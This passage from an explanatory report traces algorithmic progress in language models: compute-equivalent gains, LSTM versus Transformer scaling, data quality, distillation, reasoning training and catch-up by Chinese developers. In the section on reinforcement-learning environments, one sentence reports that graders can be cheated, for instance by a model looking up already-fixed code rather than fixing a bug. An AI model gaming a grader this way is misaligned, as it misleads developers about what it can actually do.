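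Current methods can't make good use of that combination. Kim and colleagues' 200 million tokens are about 150 million words, more than the child hears, and their best method levels off at a loss of 3.17 (a perplexity of about 24) however much compute it gets. Nobody has measured a child's loss on the same text, so we don't know how far the model falls short. But if Moravec's estimate is even roughly right, a developer with only as many words and as much computation as a child has could not produce a model that talks as well as a 13-year-old. The developer would need a better algorithm or some of the other experience that children have, because more compute would not help.

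## How much language models gained from better algorithms, 2012 to 2023

By one widely quoted estimate, training an equally good language model took about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2014. At the pace of Moore's law, chips would have become about 32 times better in a decade, so by that estimate algorithms improved far faster than chips. Later experiments suggest that most of the gain came from two ideas, and that both would have saved much less compute if companies had not kept training larger models.

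### Compute-equivalent gain

A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the compute an old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to bring a model's loss down to 3 and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 5. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, who applied it to ways of improving a finished model.

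The same method may have a different gain at a loss of 2.5. If so, it is a scale-dependent innovation, like alpha-beta pruning in chess, and no single number describes its gain.

### An estimate from 231 models

The figure of 22,000 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues collected the results of language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts, such as Wikipedia articles. For 231 models, they knew the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the loss.

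They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and assumed that better methods make parameters and tokens more effective, each at a steady yearly rate. If parameters became 50% more effective each year, for instance, a model with 100 million of them would perform as well as one with 150 million from the year before. They then estimated the yearly rates that best explain the results.

In their preferred model, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, the slowest rate in that interval would cut the compute needed about 190-fold, and the fastest about 17-million-fold. They describe their figure of a 22,000-fold reduction as a naive extrapolation of the trend from 2014 to 2023, and their data show no reduction as large as 10,000-fold. Using Shapley values, they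 attribute 60% to 95% of the progress to larger models and datasets, and 5% to 40% to better methods, which here include better training text.

The formula assumes that new methods help small and large models equally. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which large models gain more, and these predicted held-back results almost as well. The historical data don't show which assumption is right, because nearly all the large models are recent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later estimate, also assumes equal gains and leaves testing this to future work.

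### Do better laboratories use more compute?

The formula also treats every laboratory in a given year as equally skilled. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories differ in skill and decide how much compute and text to use after seeing how well their methods work.

If the laboratories with the most text also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons. The fit can't measure the quality of their methods, so it attributes the whole benefit to text. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by the effect of text, so overestimating that effect makes progress look too slow. The opposite bias could arise if laboratories with excellent methods can lead with modest datasets, while weaker rivals compensate with more text. The fit would then underestimate the effect of text, making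 progress look too fast.

Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year when better methods went with more text (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% a year when they went with less text (−0.5). The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill compares two estimates of the exponent on text to judge which case is real. The exponent is about 0.37 in experiments that change the amount of text and keep the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. If the true exponent is nine times higher than their fit, the true rate of progress might be nine times lower. Compute needs would then have halved about every six years, and the 22,000-fold saving would shrink to threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the original estimate, calls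 this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The comparison is weaker than it looks, as Whitfill partly acknowledges by calling it a first pass. The experimental formula includes E, the loss that no model can remove, but Ho and colleagues' preferred formula leaves it out. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that doubling the text used to train Gopher would have cut the total loss by only about 2%, because E makes up most of it. Fitting a formula without E to that 2% drop would give an exponent of about 0.03, even if there were no bias. Leaving out E should also shrink the estimated yearly improvement, so the rate of progress could still be about right. Ho and colleagues report that including E made little difference to the halving time.

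Whitfill's general objection still holds for any fit to historical results. Experiments avoid it, because the researcher decides which method gets how much compute.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The figures here come from the November 2026 revision, which differs a good deal from the first version.

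They compared the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for text before 2017, with the Transformer, which Google researchers published that year. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly and learns which ones matter for the next prediction. It also processes all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits GPUs, although a count of operations doesn't include that advantage.

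The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove one component from a working system and measure how much worse it gets. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older alternative. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
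|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main step, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a replacement for an older kind of unit | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for reducing the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Multiplying gains like these overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once to imitate a 2017 Transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

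They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than the original Model T did, because its other parts don't suit the engine. A test that swaps only the engine would therefore exaggerate how much engines have contributed to better cars.

Gundlach and colleagues then included other researchers' estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, threefold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold is 290 times this small-scale total.

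### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

The missing factor could come from a difference in how LSTMs and Transformers improve with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law in training compute, C, to the part of the loss above 1.9, their estimate of E.

| Design | Loss above 1.9 | Increase in compute that halves it |
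|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 / C^0.067 | 31,000-fold |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 74.9 / C^0.089 | 2,400-fold |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 / C^0.093 | 1,700-fold |

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect on compute. Halving the remaining loss takes 31,000 times more compute with the LSTM and 2,400 times more with the 2017-style Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage grows about 13-fold with each halving.

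To find the gain at any scale, let X be the compute with which an LSTM matches a Transformer trained with compute Y. Their losses are equal, so

39.7 / X^0.067 = 74.9 / Y^0.089

Solving for X gives

X = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × Y^(0.089/0.067)

The compute-equivalent gain is X/Y, so we divide both sides by Y:

gain = 0.000077 × Y^0.33

The gain is a power of compute whose exponent is the ratio of the two designs' exponents minus one, 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33. If the two designs had the same exponent, this would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

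| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 29 |
| 10¹⁹ | 130 |
| 10²¹ | 610 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1,400 |

The last row shows the amount of compute that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of the frontier in 2023. Their own figure for that row is 1,309, and the difference comes from rounding the exponents. The modern Transformer's exponent is almost the same as the 2017 version's, so six years of refinements made Transformers somewhat better but did not much change how quickly they improve with more compute.

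This explains how a statistical fit could show rapid, steady progress when there was little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards change only the size of their models. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times as large by 2025, Ho and colleagues' method would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms had not changed since the switch. Their fit also put the Transformer's own gain at only 7.2-fold, because it assumed that the new design lowers the loss by a fixed proportion. It would have attributed any further growth in the advantage to the passage of time.

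### The 3,360-fold total

The second scale-dependent innovation corrected the 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from this correction was almost nothing at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴. They use it to split the 1,309-fold gain into two steps, and add the improvements they treat as independent of scale.

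| Innovation | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | In doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 rule | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Correcting the rule | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The shares are based on the number of doublings because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total. A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained about 20-fold from better algorithms over the period, less than from better chips.

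The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations or an error in their exponents might explain the gap. But Ho and colleagues' figure is so uncertain that the two estimates may be consistent.

The main weakness of the estimate is how far it extrapolates. The LSTM runs used at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the total applies to models trained with about 100,000 times as much compute. The points lie very close to the fitted lines, but this doesn't show that the lines stay straight over the next five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The first version of the paper, which extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP, gave a total above 20,000-fold.

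The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers and almost nobody has done the same for large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate for both designs, and they found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version they used. But better settings might still give the LSTM a steeper line.

The 3.7-fold gain from correcting the 2020 rule was calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and the calculation assumes that developers had followed the rule exactly. For the compute used on GPT-3, the rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it calls for about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the same formulas, the gain from the correction would have been about 11-fold for a developer who followed the rule, but only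 threefold for OpenAI.

On the other hand, the estimated share of scale-dependent innovations could be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. The gain is sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Gundlach and colleagues assume a twofold gain at every scale.

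They ran no experiments on data quality, but Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models with each year's published methods on each year's public text, from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on easy questions, most of them multiple-choice. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and the newer methods a 3.7-fold increase. Their reported yearly rate for changing both together comes to about 15-fold over the six years, far less than 44-fold, the product of the separate gains. The gains from text and methods therefore overlap, much as those from the parts of a Transformer do. They compared only Transformers, so the experiment didn't measure the gain from switching from LSTMs. But it suggests that much of the apparent progress in algorithms after 2019 came from choosing better text.

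### Speech, small models and a rebuilt LSTM

Droppo and Elibol (2021) had found before Gundlach and colleagues that Transformers benefit more from compute than LSTMs do. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, they trained both designs on 23,000 hours of speech recorded in people's homes. The LSTM did better at small sizes, and the Transformer caught up as the models grew. To halve the removable loss, the LSTM needed 64 times more compute and the Transformer 34 times more.

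The Transformer's advantage also grows with compute in speech, but more slowly than in text. The exponents were 0.167 and 0.197, so the advantage grows as the 0.18 power of compute. A million times more compute would make it about 12 times as large in speech, compared with about 90 times in text.

Sanderson and colleagues divided innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, and tested several of each in small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent ones, such as rotary encoding, gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly level with the baseline. This supports the idea that some methods are useless or harmful until models reach a certain size. The tests don't show how much these methods help beyond that size, because even the larger model was too small to benefit from them.

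For the Transformer, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20- to 50-fold from the figures in the original 2017 paper. The best rival for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a small Transformer did about as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a 23-fold gain that was observed directly rather than extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues' fit gives a gain of about 90-fold over an LSTM at the same compute. The two figures are for different tasks and rival designs, so they don't contradict each other, but the lower one is a reason for caution about the higher.

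The results in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) are the hardest to reconcile with a simple account of the Transformer's contribution. The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM that can process a training text in parallel. In 672 training runs, with up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, it reached a lower loss than a standard Transformer at every level of compute tested. Some of the researchers work for a company that develops the xLSTM, and they used long passages of text, on which the Transformer needs a lot of compute because it compares every token with every other. Even so, these runs were far larger than Gundlach and colleagues' and needed no extrapolation.

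The Transformer's 1,400-fold advantage is therefore over the LSTM that people had in 2012, and it is at a disadvantage, with a gain factor below one, against the LSTM that Beck and colleagues built.

### Dividing the credit between ideas and compute

Gundlach and colleagues give a more general example of how the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while the same models' advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold.

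Even at a single scale, the measured advantage of Transformers over LSTMs also depends on which model sets the target loss. An LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, while a Transformer would need about 1/230 as much compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The first ratio is larger because the Transformer's loss is lower, and the gap between the designs is wider at lower losses.

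The order of events matters here too, as it did with the bird program. Suppose we start with an LSTM trained on 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the compute used for AlexNet, and end with a Transformer trained on 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. By the fitted lines, the improvement equals what the LSTM would gain from about 39 million times more compute. The table divides that improvement for each of the two possible orders, with shares again in doublings.

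| Order | Credit to the Transformer | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer first | 49-fold (22%) | 790,000-fold (78%) |
| Compute first | 1,400-fold (41%) | 28,000-fold (59%) |

Physical compute rose 28,000-fold in both rows. The remaining factor of about 28 requires both changes, so the order decides which one gets it.

The counterfactual test gives a clearer answer because it fixes the date and the starting point. For a researcher in 2012 with AlexNet's two GPUs and a week to use them, the Transformer would have helped about as much as a 49-fold increase in compute. No laboratory could have raised its budget that much for an unproven language model, so the missing idea probably limited anyone with those resources more than compute did. This estimate is only slightly outside the range of the experiments, so it is much more reliable than the one for 2023. However, it assumes that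 the researcher also had the Transformer's supporting parts, some of which date from 2014 to 2016.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP the gain would have been about sixfold, and a first attempt with poor settings could easily have hidden it. Scale-dependent ideas are therefore hard to recognise on small computers, so compute limits which ideas people find as well as how much those ideas help. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built Transformer would have beaten an LSTM by so much that somebody was bound to notice. The same argument is relevant to whether automated researchers could make rapid progress without more chips.

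The experiments don't show that progress in algorithms would have nearly stopped if compute had stopped growing. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large models because they expected to train large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that help small ones. The experiments can't account for those methods because they only test how much existing ones help on a small computer.

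## Chatbots since 2022: scale, better data and training to reason

The estimates for 2012 to 2023 end soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They are based on how well models predict text, which became a poor guide to progress once developers began training models to follow instructions and solve problems. A model can get much better at algebra without getting better at predicting Wikipedia. Studies of the years since 2022 mostly use benchmark scores instead.

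### 809 models and one exam

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, from the model's training compute, release period and developer. They attributed whatever the formula couldn't predict to the individual model.

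The formula uses odds. A model that scores 30% after a correction for lucky guesses has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. On average, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds by 2.2, which would raise that score to about 49%.

Mertens and colleagues used the formula to explain two changes. The top score in their data rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell. Google's Flan-UL2 passed 15% with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with a fiftieth as much. The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds.

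| Factor | Top score | Modest score with less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 18 | 0.25 |
| Progress shared by all developers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The developer's own advantage | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| The individual model | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 13 | 1.1 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They estimate that the top model's compute grew about 5,000-fold, while shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. The growth in compute alone would have raised the top model's odds by more than they actually rose. For the modest score, better techniques made up for the reduction in compute. When the researchers included small developers, the compute needed for that score fell 8,000-fold.

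The 5,000-fold figure is probably much too high. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so the study relies on a website's estimates for 16 of them. Its figure for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times Epoch AI's estimate for the much later GPT-6 Astra. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, which would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The starting point, Llama 2, is also low, because GPT-4 came out four months earlier and used 26 times as much compute. The 5,000-fold rise therefore combines a 26-fold gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4, a 19-fold disagreement about GPT-4.5's compute, and a tenfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which is the only part that reflects growth at the frontier.

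With the lower figure for GPT-4.5, the same formula implies that compute multiplied the odds by about 7. That is still three-quarters of the improvement on the study's logarithmic scale, so compute remains the largest factor. The lower figure also removes most of the oddity in the table's fourth row, where GPT-4.5 seems to perform unusually badly for its compute. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 estimated models, and compute was still the largest factor.

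The 7.5-fold estimate for shared progress is also sensitive to which models are included. It is the increase in compute that would have improved the odds as much as a later release date did. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds by only 1.6, so the estimate rises to about 50-fold. Among all 122 models from major developers, it falls to about twofold.

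The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because it had no figures for the compute they use to do this. With these models included, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so they miss most of the period in which reasoning models took over.

### Better text

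The developer's own advantage, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", varies widely. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60 times. But the term covers datasets as well as methods. Microsoft is known for Phi, a series of small models trained largely on textbook-like passages generated by other models, so much of its advantage may come from its data.

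The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers used to train models on web pages with little filtering. They now filter the pages more heavily, rewrite them, and add text made for the tasks they want a model to do. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has nearly the same design as Llama 2 but does far better on tests. Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new text to separate their effects. Patel and a co-author did roughly that in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, and found that newer text brought a larger gain than newer designs.

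Other experiments that change only the text support the same conclusion. Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens from each of three filtered web collections, and *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that their average scores on ten tests were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. That seven-point spread is larger than the gain from the new design feature that the paper was written to test. In the collection that produced the highest score, a model had rewritten many of the pages. The paper suggests this helped because a model learns a fact more reliably when the fact appears in varied wording.

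*FLUX* (2026) expresses the difference between two training datasets as compute. Models trained on DCLM, a widely used public collection, needed 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach the same average score that models trained on FLUX's own selection of web text reached with 8.0 × 10²⁰. The better selection therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5. A better algorithm could produce the same gain, so the effects of data and algorithms can't be distinguished using only compute and scores.

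However, better data may improve a model more narrowly than a better algorithm does. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for that, so choosing training text that resembles exam questions seems to improve a model with no loss elsewhere.

### A millionfold in six years

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the estimates of software progress. Their error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess for progress across all stages of training was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

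Ho then checked the guess of tenfold progress a year against two models, OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Six years at that rate would multiply to 10⁶, so GPT-2's methods and data would have needed a million times as much compute to match DeepSeek-V3. But both models are Transformers, and Ho doubted that the differences in design could account for a factor of a million.

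The experiments described earlier explain far less than a million-fold gain. Patel and a co-author found that better text and methods together gave about a 15-fold gain from 2019 to 2025. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting the rule for dividing compute between parameters and text gave about an 18-fold gain at 10²⁴ FLOP. Multiplying the two gives 270, which leaves a factor of 3,700 unexplained. At twofold a year, the bottom of Ho's range, six years of progress would come to only 64-fold.

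Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent innovations both explain part of the gap, but isn't sure either is large enough. In the year before Ho's review, models improved without much growth in training compute. This favours data, because a method that helps only as compute grows can't easily explain the improvement.

It may also be a mistake to try to account for the whole factor of a million. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, so the imaginary GPT-2 would need 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Under the 20-token rule, that run would use about 3,200 trillion tokens, ten times the estimated stock of public text. Nobody could carry it out, and even if someone did, the resulting model might still be worse at mathematics than DeepSeek-V3. Calculating a compute-equivalent gain assumes that more compute would eventually have produced the same result, so the size of the factor means very little where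 only different data would have done so.

### Data that computers make

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% of the compute.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for models trained on worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek used these answers to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

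| Model | Parameters used per token | Competition mathematics (AIME) | School competition problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

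The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on the easier mathematics but less than half on the harder problems and the science. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation reduces compute several-fold if the student has to keep a broad range of skills, and by much more if it needs only a few.

These savings leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model behind the 50-fold saving in the study of 809 models, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then training the result on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as teacher. The study counts only that last stage. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens had taken about 6 × 15 billion × 8 trillion, or 7 × 10²³ FLOP, almost six times what Flan-UL2 used. If that training is included, there was no saving. But a company needs to train a teacher only once and can then use it to make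 many smaller models.

Synthetic data is training data that a computer generates. Examples include data produced for distillation, Nvidia's rewritten web pages and AlphaZero's practice games. The rules of Go determined who had won AlphaZero's games, but a language model's answer may be wrong, and Banko and Brill found in 2001 that mistakes pile up when programs label their own training text.

Reinforcement-learning environments deal with this by checking the answers. An environment is a setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a travel website, and each task in it has a grader. The task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks whether the model found it. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones.

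Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for a guide published in January 2026. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000 to build, and one company estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. A bad task can therefore waste more money on compute than it cost to build. Some graders are easy to cheat. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

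Tasks also have to match the model's ability, because the model learns by comparing its successes with its failures. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance falls to 6%, and nearly all the compute is wasted. Tasks that are useless to a weak model can therefore be valuable to a stronger one, so more pretraining compute makes the same data more useful.

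All this makes it hard to say whether an improvement came from compute, data or algorithms. The worked solutions that a model learns from are data, but a computer produced them, people wrote the tasks, and the method depends on an algorithm for learning from successful attempts. A student model's training data largely pass on the benefit of compute that somebody used earlier.

### Training to reason

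OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long chain of steps before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models. They used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o, which they took to be o1's starting point, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA, the science test in the table above, they estimated about nine times as much. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about tenfold, within a range from 1 to 100. That is larger than the Transformer's measured gain at small scale, and the extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

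Some of the benefit comes from using more compute to answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can respond with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg compared the two modes with each other and with the previous version. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which for a tenfold gain means roughly threefold each. But extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times longer, which makes each one more expensive to produce.

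The estimate depends on guesses about which model was developed from which, and the fitted curve does not account for other improvements made in the same period. The gain also varies by task. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, including one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken. It helped most in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

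Reasoning training also helps explain why GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Every previous GPT had used more than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on trend. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* found that larger models were still getting better. It used Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much extra pretraining compute usually helps. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that relationship predicted.

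Training a larger model was no longer the cheapest way to improve performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train afterwards. If reasoning methods cut the pretraining needed for the same performance tenfold, OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, a total of $22 million instead of $202 million.

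OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and had both advantages. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments and more high-quality tasks than OpenAI had, at a time when Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting. If this outside inference is right, GPT-5 was limited by tasks, time and compute for experiments. OpenAI could have afforded a larger final training run. Its total spending on compute for research and development was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

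The saving could not last, because developers were increasing compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI. At that rate, reasoning training that costs $2 million would cost $200 million eight months later, as much as pretraining. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training had already taken about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. Epoch AI also correctly predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than four times as much as GPT-4.5, if GPT-4.5 took ten times as much as GPT-4.

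### Catching up is faster than leading

"Software progress" can mean two things. At the frontier, it means how much the best models would improve through better methods and data if compute stayed the same. For developers who are catching up, it means how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance falls. Catching up should be faster, because followers know the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can learn from the leader's outputs.

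It is also easier to measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how much compute models needed to reach each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, the paper fits a line to the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year by the median of these lines and about 60-fold by a weighted average.

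Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About seven months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion parameters for each token and took less than a tenth of the compute to train. The newer model did better on most tests. But it was trained partly to imitate larger Qwen3 models, and it generates so much reasoning before answering that it can cost more to use.

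The method is sensitive to which model reaches a score first. In February 2025, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass one of the levels, using a huge amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with far less. The drop reflects how much compute Grok 3 used, rather than discoveries made in that week. Cases like this can make individual lines implausibly steep, and Ho mentions one that implies 30,000-fold progress a year. The median of 16-fold is less affected by them than the average.

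Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, doubts that fast rates like these reflect a stream of new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes issue with three well-known figures. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that progress is now about fourfold a year. Over the seven years or so that Amodei had been working on Transformers, that would be 4⁷, or about 16,000-fold. Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have been worth perhaps tenfold, with much of the rest coming from data. (Amodei was describing the current rate, so the seven-year total may be unfair.)

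Another of the three figures is that the computation needed to run a model of given quality falls by a factor of three each year. Byrnes accepts that figure but attributes most of it to distillation. A reader objected that distillation should give a single jump, after which small and large models improve together. Byrnes replied that a model of fixed size keeps getting better as the models it is distilled from improve. If so, the compute needed for a given score can fall every year even if the distillation method stays the same.

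Byrnes also checks the rate of progress against the cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI used about $43,000 of computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, including the effects of cheaper chips and better training text. At tenfold a year, it would have fallen 10-million-fold. The comparison excludes reasoning training and uses small models, which benefit little from innovations that depend on scale. It is therefore strong evidence against very fast progress in making small, simple models, but weaker evidence about frontier models.

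### Chinese developers with fewer chips

Chinese companies are the main practical test of how far methods and data can replace compute, because US export controls limit the chips they can buy. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched o1 within months, with an estimated tenth of the training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

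On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The catch-up rates imply a similar delay. If the compute needed for a given score falls 16- to 60-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach that score seven to ten months later. This agreement is only suggestive, because the rates are partly based on efficiency records set by Chinese models.

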